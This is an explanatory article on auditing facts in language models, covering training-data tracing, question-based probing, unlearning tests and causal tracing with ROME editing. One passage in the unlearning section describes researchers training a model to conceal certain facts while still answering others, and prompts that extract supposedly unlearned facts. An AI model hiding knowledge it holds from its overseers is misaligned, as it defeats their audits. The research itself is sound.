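# Auditing specific facts in a language model: what the weights, the training text and the model's answers can show

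## What it means to audit a fact

Auditing a fact in a language model means establishing whether the model's training text contained the fact, whether the model stores it now, and which piece of text put it there. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. It can answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" without looking anything up. Its answer, right or wrong, is a product of training and is difficult to trace to its source.

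### How a fact gets into a model

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the run and repeats the process. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set through training. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in snippets of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times.

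The snippets come from the pre-training corpus. This stage is called pre-training because developers usually fine-tune the model afterwards, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. When the model processes a question, it also computes many temporary numbers, called activations, which last only while it processes that question.

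Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk". Early in training, the model assigns almost no probability to "Boardwalk" after "at the", and the training algorithm raises that probability slightly. The algorithm doesn't separate this fact about Oasis from general competence in English, so the same update also makes the model slightly more likely to predict *some* venue after "first gig at the".

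The Oasis example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which uses it only as an illustration and reports no model's result for it. The paper defines a fact as a proposition about an ordered pair of entities, a subject (Oasis) and an object (the Boardwalk), where the subject is whichever the source text mentions first. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition as a formula, (entity, relation) → value. Both definitions leave out much of what people ordinarily call knowledge, such as why a war began or how to bake bread. Audits concentrate on the facts that fit these definitions because they have short answers that someone can mark right or wrong.

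### Three questions that sound like one

Someone who asks whether a model "knows" where Oasis first played could be asking whether some text in its training stated the fact, whether its finished weights now hold the fact, or whether a particular text, such as one fan page, caused the model to answer as it does. Experiments have shown in several ways that the answers to these questions can differ, so one can't stand in for another. Finding the sentence in the corpus, for instance, doesn't show that the model learned the fact there.

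Models fail to learn much of what they are shown. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured this in *NanoKnow* using nanochat, a family of small models whose pre-training corpus of about 97 million web documents is public. They took 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, searched the corpus for documents containing the answer, and used another language model to discard those where the answer appeared by coincidence. At least one document remained for 66% of the questions. On those questions, the best model, with 2.2 billion weights, answered 25% correctly by strict string matching, or 28% when a language model did the marking. Accuracy rose with repetition, more than doubling in all but the smallest models between questions with one to five supporting documents and questions with more than fifty.

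Those figures probably overstate how much the models failed to learn. Gu and colleagues assume a model was exposed to every document in the corpus, which is right only if the training run covered the whole corpus. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a fact is missing. Calderon and colleagues stress that a model may reproduce a fact in a context like the original and still fail to answer a plain question about it.

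Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed the doubt about what a model had seen in training by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added documents stating these facts to the training text of bilingual models, aiming for 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 documents per fact in each language. Then they asked multiple-choice questions and estimated how much a document in one language helped with questions in the other. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million weights, a document in the other language helped 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question, so a thousand Arabic documents would help with an English question about as much as nine English ones. The figure rose to only 5.9% in a model with 7 billion weights. Whether such a model holds a fact therefore depends on the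 language of the question.

The result of an audit can also depend on when in training the model is tested. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an already trained model with about a billion weights was trained on the same documents 100 times. Its prediction error fell and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts in the documents peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so ordinary pre-training may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test the finished model rather than an earlier version.

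A model can also hold a fact that its training text never stated. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers deliberately produced this mismatch by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, on statements of distance and direction between well-known cities and five places with meaningless labels such as "City 50337". The statements never named the hidden cities and only used well-known cities at least 2,000 km from them. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them against figures it had memorised. After about 5,000 statements per place, the model identified City 50337 as Paris, and correctly answered questions about its country and food, more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky answers. Someone who searched the training text for "City 50337 is Paris" would have found nothing and could have wrongly concluded that the model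 did not hold the fact.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The paper calls the effect unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex hidden structures, and thousands of statements about one place are far more hints than most facts get on the web. Gu and colleagues found little sign of this effect in a nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights, which scored 0.8% on the Google questions for which they found no supporting document. That result may not hold for a model many times larger.

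A right answer can also be a guess. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may continue with "Sweden" because it has learned the fact, or because the name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, 2024) examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably rested on shortcuts of this kind, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. They also gave models sentences about people who do not exist and collected thousands of confident completions, which cannot have come from memory. The count of 510 is less certain than it looks, because a model may also have learned the birthplace of someone with a Swedish-sounding name. Still, a model that links Oasis with Manchester,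 and Manchester's music clubs with the Boardwalk, could correctly name the Boardwalk as an Oasis venue without having seen a sentence that says so.

That leaves the question of cause, which is awkward even when everything else is in order. Suppose 400 pages in the corpus mention the gig at the Boardwalk and the model answers correctly. Take away any one page and the answer would almost certainly stay the same, so no single page is responsible, although the 400 together are. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) sets out a further difficulty: with a corpus this large, nobody has a list of the truly responsible examples against which to check a tracing method. (The paper's way round this is the one Gaber and colleagues took later, which is to add invented facts.)

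The training text responsible for a model's answer does not have to state the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) traced the answers of a model with 8 billion weights back to its training text. A classical keyword search was better than the paper's best tracing method at finding passages that state a fact, but passages that do not state it could still sway the model's prediction. As models improved, the passages that influenced a prediction overlapped more with those that state the fact.

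### Why there is no entry to look up

All this would be much easier if either the weights or the corpus had an entry for Oasis, but neither does. The sizes of a recent model and its training text show why. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) is the technical report on a model that Yandex, the Russian internet company, trained from scratch and released. The model has 80 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are used for any one token. The first and by far the longest of its four training stages ran over 17.5 trillion tokens. If a token averages four bytes (an assumption, not Yandex's figure), that is about 70 terabytes of text, counting repeated passages each time they appear in training. The true number could well be higher, because Russian letters take two bytes each in the usual encoding. At two bytes each (another assumption), the weights would fill 160 gigabytes, less than a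 four-hundredth of that, so what they retain is not a copy of the text.

Yandex's training settings also show how little trace one sentence leaves in the weights. In the first stage, the algorithm adjusted the weights once for every 33 million tokens, or a little over half a million times in all. A sentence about the Boardwalk is perhaps a dozen tokens long, and it shares a single adjustment with about 33 million tokens of other text. Later adjustments change the same weights again, so the finished weights contain no record of which passage changed which number.

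Zhao and colleagues trained small models to look facts up in an external database, where each fact has its own entry. They filled the database with 54.6 million facts drawn from Wikipedia and left the looked-up values out of the training error, so training did little to store them in the weights. An auditor can read the row for Napoleon's birthplace to see what the system has stored, and can delete the row to remove the fact. They write that an ordinary model spreads facts and linguistic patterns together over billions of opaque weights, which makes any one fact hard to inspect, verify or update. Their own models had at most 382 million weights, so the design is some way from replacing the ordinary kind. Quanta Magazine notes that researchers can record all of an ordinary model's weights and activations and still have no explanation of what it will do with a new prompt.

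The corpus is at least readable, but developers train on raw text rather than curated databases of facts, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) points out. What a model holds therefore reflects the uneven coverage of that text. Yandex's corpus mixes web pages with books, source code, scientific papers, news, scanned documents and text that other models wrote, and no index lists the claims in it. Even Yandex had to run a special check to discover that its corpus lacked more than 60% of the web pages it had found useful for a set of factual questions.

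A search engine over the corpus matches strings of characters, but the same claim can be worded in many ways. Yandex deliberately rewrote facts in different ways, because models learn a fact better from varied wordings than from repeats of the same page. One of its examples starts from the statement that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703. In the rewritten version, a guide on a riverboat tells tourists that "our city" began with the fortress they are passing, which Peter founded in 1703. This version states the same fact, but a search for the city's name would miss it. A search about the band Oasis could likewise miss a review that refers only to "the Gallagher brothers". It could also return a page about a desert resort, because "oasis" and "boardwalk" are ordinary English words that could easily appear together there.

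### Who needs such audits

When a model says something false, developers need to know why. If the corpus contains the error, they can remove it. If the model was guessing, there may be no text to remove, and if it holds the correct fact but fails to produce it, cleaning the corpus will not help. Hazardous knowledge is a more serious case. *Connecting the Dots* was motivated by the worry that even if a developer deleted every explicit account of how to synthesise a pathogen, a model could piece the method together from descriptions of standard laboratory work left in the corpus. Searching the text cannot rule this out, so somebody also has to test the model.

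People whose personal details may be in a corpus may object to a developer using the text at all, regardless of what the model learned from it, or they may care mainly about whether a stranger can get their address out of the model. Calderon and colleagues note that research on memorisation in language models has typically focused on privacy and leaked data.

Researchers who test models need to know whether the test questions were in the training text, because training on the answers inflates a model's score. Yandex had this problem with its own school and university tests, which it built from questions that users put to its assistant. Some of those questions probably came from textbooks or past exams. An untrained model's answers could not have shown the overlap, so before training, Yandex searched the corpus for runs of words that also appeared in the test questions and answers, and removed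 the matching data.

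## Asking the model: what answers reveal and hide

The simplest way to audit a fact is to ask the model about it. The auditor needs only questions and a way to mark the answers, not access to the weights or the training text. Fabio Petroni and colleagues established this approach in 2019 with LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements used to score a model by how often it supplies the missing word.

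The answer to a single fill-in-the-blank question is weak evidence of whether a model has stored a fact, because the model may guess correctly or fail only due to the question's form. An auditor learns more by asking several questions about the same fact and comparing the conditions under which the model answers correctly.

### Encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues, of Google Research and the Technion, built WikiProfile to make this comparison. It covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. Two test whether the model encodes the fact, meaning it can reproduce the fact in a context close to the one in which it probably learned it. Four test whether it can answer without that context, and the last four are multiple-choice versions of those.

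Both encoding questions use the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, usually about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. In the first, the model continues the passage. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money ends with three former members of Friends Again forming the band "along with bassist", and the correct continuation is Bobby Paterson. In the second, a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence, because a chatbot might continue the passage sensibly without naming the bassist.

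The other four questions come without the passage. Two are direct questions, which give the subject and ask for the object, and two are reverse questions, which give the object and ask for the subject. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language.

A model's answers vary because it picks tokens partly at random, so each model answered every question eight times. A second model then marked each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or "other", which covers refusals and answers that nobody could verify. The grade for a question *q* is

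g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

and the model succeeds on the question if the grade is above 0.5. It encodes the fact if it succeeds on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact only if it succeeds on all four of the questions without the passage. When a model knows a fact that it also encodes, Calderon and colleagues count the fact as recalled.

The counts below are invented to show how the rules would work for the first Oasis gig.

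| Question | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or other | Grade | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage about the gig | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Passage followed by a question | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | No |
| Direct, close to Wikipedia's wording | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Direct, everyday wording | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Reverse, close to Wikipedia's wording | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
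| Reverse, everyday wording | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | No |

The fact counts as encoded in this model, because the model can continue the passage, but not as known, because the model fails both reverse questions (a grade of exactly 0.5 is a fail). An auditor who had asked only "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" would have marked the fact as known.

A real test would also need a more specific reverse question, since other bands may have played their first gigs at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues had this problem with the film *There's Still Tomorrow*, one of several that premiered at the same festival in Rome, and solved it by naming the director in the question. They discarded facts if a web search still found more than one answer to the question.

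The grade ignores refusals, so a model that refuses seven times and answers correctly once gets a perfect 1.0. Calderon and colleagues report that partly correct and "other" answers make up less than 5% of the total, so this hardly affects their results. Someone testing whether a model reveals a private address should count refusals separately, because they would matter more there.

### What thirteen models could recall

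Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, each with and without "thinking", the intermediate text a model can generate before its final answer. They report that Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 about 34% (the paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%). With thinking, the two models still failed to recall 11–12%.

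Even recent models differ widely in how many facts they encode. GPT-5.2 encoded 92% of the facts. In Gemma 3, a family of smaller Google models, the share encoded rose from 15% in the model with 1 billion weights to 77% in the one with 27 billion. The share that the model encoded but could not recall even with thinking also rose, from 13% to 32%. A wrong answer from a small model is thus fairly good evidence that it lacks the fact. It is weaker evidence for GPT-5.2, which had encoded more than 70% of the facts it failed on.

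The size of the recall problem depends partly on the scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in one attempt out of two, but as known only if it succeeds in four out of four. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for only about 65%, based on the paper's totals. The strict rule suits an auditor checking whether users can rely on the model, but someone worried about a leak needs to know whether *any* question gets the fact out.

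The study found no significant difference between formal and everyday phrasings in 104 comparisons. Rarity mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text, but the larger gap in recall suggests that many obscure facts are in the weights but hard to get out.

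In a 2024 paper, Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the weaker performance on reverse questions the reversal curse. They found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to answer "What is B?". One explanation is that training stores the link in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues dispute this because the disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse version. They conclude that the models hold the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer.

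However, multiple-choice questions may be too easy to show that a model holds a particular fact. One of the study's examples asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is among the four options. A model can rule that option out without knowing anything about Paterson. It may also associate the wrong bands less strongly with the other names in the question. A right answer therefore shows only that the model has some useful association.

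When models trained to think did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Thinking also made these models more consistently right across the eight attempts, so Calderon and colleagues rejected the explanation that it simply produced more varied answers, some of which were right by luck.

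It is harder to rule out that the models worked the answers out, for instance by going from Oasis to Manchester to its clubs. Calderon and colleagues argue that this explanation is needlessly complicated when the model already stores the answer. But they concede that a model lacking one fact about Oasis may also lack the related facts it would need for such reasoning, which could produce the same pattern. An answer that comes only after thinking is therefore weaker evidence of storage than an immediate one.

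### Could the passage give the answer away?

The encoding figures are open to a similar doubt. With a hundred words of context, a model might infer an answer that it never stored. Someone who had read elsewhere that Paterson played bass in Glasgow in the 1980s could guess the end of the Love and Money passage without having read who formed the band.

As a precaution, Calderon and colleagues used a language model to screen out guessable answers, such as the country in which the airline Airlink is based when the passage has just mentioned Johannesburg. They also switched thinking off for the encoding questions. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts from the same passages, so writing fluent English isn't enough for a model to get most of the answers from the passages.

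That comparison cannot rule out inference by a much stronger model, which has more related knowledge to draw on, and the study did not test for this directly. A direct test could use passages about events after the model's training text ends. The model could answer those correctly only by inference or luck, so its rate of correct answers would show how far to discount the 95–98%.

The encoding questions could also miss facts that a model holds. This seems to be rare, because fewer than 0.5% of facts in any model were known without thinking and yet failed the encoding test. But this check would not detect facts that a model can neither complete nor answer questions about. Some researchers look for such hidden knowledge in a model's activations, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might reveal much of it in ordinary answers.

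WikiProfile also tests only facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training text. Results could be very different for facts from a local newspaper or an internal company document. Cost is less of an obstacle, since a full test of one leading model cost about $500.

### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

Asking a model to confirm a statement is different from asking it to produce one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the two abilities develop. They invented 150 facts, including that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and put each into ten differently worded sentences. They then fine-tuned eight openly available models on these sentences and tested throughout training whether each model could name the cure, accept the right name and reject a wrong one.

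The models consistently learned to verify statements before they could produce the answers themselves. For a time, they judged the statements well above chance but almost never produced the answers. This gap usually closed with enough training, although it never did in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models. The training error could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so it could not be used to tell whether a model had the gap.

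When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off. A yes-or-no question can therefore detect a fact that the model can't yet state or can no longer state, which makes it a useful second test of whether a hazardous or private fact remains.

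Yes-or-no answers need careful scoring, because a model that always agrees will accept every true statement. Davidson and colleagues combine acceptance of true answers with rejection of false ones:

score = (1 − a) × P(accepts a true answer) + a × P(rejects a false answer)

If *a* is the share of proposed answers that are false, a model can get a test score equal to the larger of *a* and 1 − *a* by always saying yes or always saying no, so that amount is subtracted from its test score. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted 80% of true final scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If half the proposals are false, its test score is 0.84, which is 0.34 higher than it would get by always saying yes. When asked to state the final score itself, it was right about half the time.

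The choice of false answers also affects the result. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as France's capital much more easily than it can reject "London". A test of the Boardwalk fact should offer other Manchester clubs as alternatives, because a model could reject Wembley Stadium from general knowledge alone.

In their last experiment, they trained a model on one answer, then on sentences that gave a different one. The model now gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to confirm each answer, it confirmed both the old and the new. The training sentences had never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often leave this out too. An auditor checking whether a correction worked must therefore both ask the open question and test whether the model rejects the old answer.

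These were short, clear sentences the researchers added after pre-training, so the results may not fully apply to facts a model learns from the web. Tests on GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were at least consistent with them. As coverage rose from lottery numbers to basketball scores to share prices, the models became able to verify facts before they could state them. They were also worse at rejecting the wrong song for a chart position when that song had held the position a week earlier or later.

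Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve the models' ability to state these facts, which seems to conflict with WikiProfile. However, they compared different amounts of reasoning, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. Reasoning may also help less with scores and prices because few related memories could lead a model to a particular number.

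### Letting the model choose the subjects

All these tests cover only facts that somebody thought to ask about. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tried to avoid this limit by having models write encyclopaedias from memory. Each model's first article was about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model marked names in each article as links. Software then removed duplicates and overly general terms, and the model wrote a new article about each remaining name. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, generated about a million articles this way for about $3,500.

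To check the results, Saeed and Razniewski had another model split articles into individual claims, up to ten per article, and compare them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia covered 567 of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects from the GPT-5 mini collection. On those subjects, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither confirmed nor refuted the other 30.5%. It supported 84.6% of claims about subjects two links away from Vannevar Bush, but only 56% of claims about subjects six links away. The share of contradicted claims stayed at about 1%.

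The low rate of contradiction does not show that the other claims are true, because evidence can contradict a claim only if it covers the same point. Saeed and Razniewski interpret the growing unverifiable share as real knowledge that the evidence does not cover. Some of it clearly is. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of a linguistics association, Wikipedia supported four, and a wider set of websites supported five more. For the rest, it is safer to adopt the view in their companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), where they write that unverifiable claims may be obscure knowledge or plausible invention and that the evidence cannot show which. They also warn that even the subject of an article may not exist.

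Omissions are even harder to interpret. Saeed and Razniewski state that a missing fact is no evidence that the model lacks it. The model wrote each article once, with settings that make it choose the most probable wording, so the articles leave out anything it would have mentioned only on another attempt. In the portion they compared with other models, GPT-5 mini's articles averaged just under 900 words, and an article of that length on Oasis could easily leave out the first gig.

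There might not be an article on the band. A subject enters the collection only if an earlier article links to it, and the run stopped before the software had followed every link. If two links to different things both read "Oasis", the software treats the second as a repeat of the first, so if the first link meant a desert spring, the band may not get an article. The subjects also varied greatly between models. Saeed and Razniewski ran GPT-5 mini and two openly available models from the same starting point and compared about 120,000 articles from each. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections.

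An inventory like this is good for finding things nobody would have thought to ask about, including errors, but to check a particular fact, an auditor still has to ask the model about it.

### When a model stops answering

A model can also fail to answer because somebody trained it not to. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused most requests to state facts with little coverage. They think OpenAI probably chose this behavior deliberately. The model didn't refuse yes-or-no questions about the same facts in this way.

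The problem is most serious with unlearning, which means further training to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to build a weapon. Afterwards, the model usually no longer answers the relevant questions. It may have lost the facts, or it may only have learned not to produce them, in which case someone could get them back.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Suppose a model has unlearned a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Its weights should not predictably differ from what they would have been if the true year were different. Mathematically, the weights and the answer should share zero mutual information, so even a perfect reader of the weights could do no better than guess.

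Nobody can check directly whether unlearning has removed a fact from a model's weights. In one practical test, researchers had a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and asked it about the remaining fifth. Because the facts are unrelated, such as the dates of different events, retraining on some doesn't teach the model the others. If the model can again answer questions about the remaining fifth, the information must still have been in the weights.

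Facts from pre-training did come back. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, and with each one the retrained model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The share of knowledge that survived would be somewhat lower, because the questions were multiple-choice and the ratio doesn't subtract lucky guesses. To check that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers, they used invented birthdays that a model had never seen. After training on some of them, the model got at most 31% of the others right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

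When Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods resisted recovery much better, keeping it below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Tests that plant facts and then remove them may therefore make an unlearning method look more effective than it would be on facts learned in pre-training.

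*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) criticizes standard measures of unlearning for using straightforward questions, which don't test whether cleverly constructed prompts could still extract the unlearned facts. It tries four categories of such prompts on models treated with four unlearning methods. A successful extraction shows that the information survived, but an auditor who fails to extract it may just not have found the right prompt.

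Retraining has the same limitation, and Deeb and Roger don't claim that their test can certify removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, bringing some facts back might leave the rest hidden. They tried to create a difficult case by training a model to conceal certain birthdays while still giving others. This training lowered its accuracy on the concealed birthdays to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They caution that hiding they engineered themselves may not resemble what happens in practice.

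## Locating and editing a fact in the weights

An auditor with access to a model's internals can change some of its internal numbers, run it again and see whether the answer about Oasis changes. Researchers use such interventions for localisation, which means identifying the parts of a model that matter for its output on a given fact. They also use them for editing, which means changing the weights so that the model gives a different answer. The best-known early work treated these as two steps of one process, first finding where the fact is and then rewriting it there. Later experiments showed that success at one is a poor predictor of success at the other.

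### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of activations for every token and adds to it in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. In "Oasis played their first gig at the", attention carries information about "Oasis" to the final "the", where the model predicts the next word.

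The idea that feed-forward layers store facts goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. These layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Leaving out some constants, each one computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the token's list of activations. Each row of the matrix K is a "key", and x · Kᵀ measures how strongly x matches each key. The function f turns negative matches into zero. Each row of V is a "value", and the layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the strength of its key's match.

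To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students read the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key most strongly and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. A key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows. In the upper layers, the word a value promoted most was the actual next word in its key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

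The patterns are much broader than single facts, so they don't amount to an entry for Oasis. A typical piece of text activates hundreds of the 4,096 key–value pairs in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the word ranked highest in a layer's output was not the top-ranked word of any single pair. Researchers still use the analogy, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the layer does.

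### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which activations matter when a model recalls a particular fact. The method runs the same prompt repeatedly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
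2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and will probably name the wrong city.
3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the subject again, but at one token and one layer they put back the activations saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

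They repeat the third step for every token and layer. If restoring one set of activations brings "Seattle" back, that set carried information the model needed. The measure is

indirect effect = P(Seattle after restoration) − P(Seattle after corruption)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one set of activations raised the probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the original drop.

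Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward layers' output at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject after the model has processed the whole name, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

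These are averages, and single facts can look quite different. The location is also approximate, because in practice researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. The method finds important activations, but it doesn't show whether the weights of those layers store the fact.

### Rewriting one fact

To answer it, Meng and colleagues tried to overwrite facts in a single feed-forward layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k into the output Wk. It first finds a key k\* that represents the subject, by averaging the layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name over 50 short random contexts. Next it searches for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer. This search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating the Space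 Needle as the same kind of thing. Finally, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the covariance of the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and it reflects how often and in what combinations they occur. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\* while changing the outputs for the sampled keys as little as possible. The update is "rank one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

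A two-dimensional example shows how this edit affects other facts. Let W be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and let C also be the identity. Let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 2). Then Λ = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
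| (0, 1), no overlap with the edited key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partial overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The edit was not meant to affect the key (0.6, 0.8), but that key now produces the output intended for (1, 0). The edit adds Λ to each key's output in proportion to the key's overlap with k\*, which is 0.6 here. If (1, 0) stood for Oasis and (0.6, 0.8) for the Stone Roses, another Manchester band, giving Oasis a new first venue could also give the Stone Roses that venue. Related subjects are the most likely to be changed by mistake because the model represents them in similar ways.

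The covariance limits this damage for common keys, sometimes by increasing it for rare ones. Suppose the Wikipedia sample had contained (0.6, 0.8) nine times and the other two keys once each. The same edit would then turn (0.6, 0.8) into about (0.51, 0.98), much closer to the original. But (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged, would become about (0.64, −0.28). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so an edit can avoid affecting other keys much more easily.

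*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out the criteria researchers usually use to judge an edit. The model should give the new answer (reliability), give it to reworded questions (generalisability) and answer unrelated questions as before (locality). Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, for such tests. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in 100% of cases, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

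One of the edits changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After ROME made this edit, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. When two rival methods made the same edit, the model also described Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, as a medical scientist. With ROME, the model still called Millikan an astronomer, an error it had made before the edit.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring localisation and editing, adds that an edit should not make the model worse overall. ROME's edits sometimes do. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to over a million in extreme cases, but hardly affected a newer Llama model. ROME also edits only one fact at a time, while its successor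 MEMIT (2023) edits many at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation of their tracing results, because edits generalised best, on average, in the middle layers that tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues checked whether this held for individual facts. They chose 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already completed correctly. Many of these facts seemed to lie outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, with some in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20.

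They then edited each fact at nine different layers. For each edit, they measured how far the probability of the false answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6, its usual target, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

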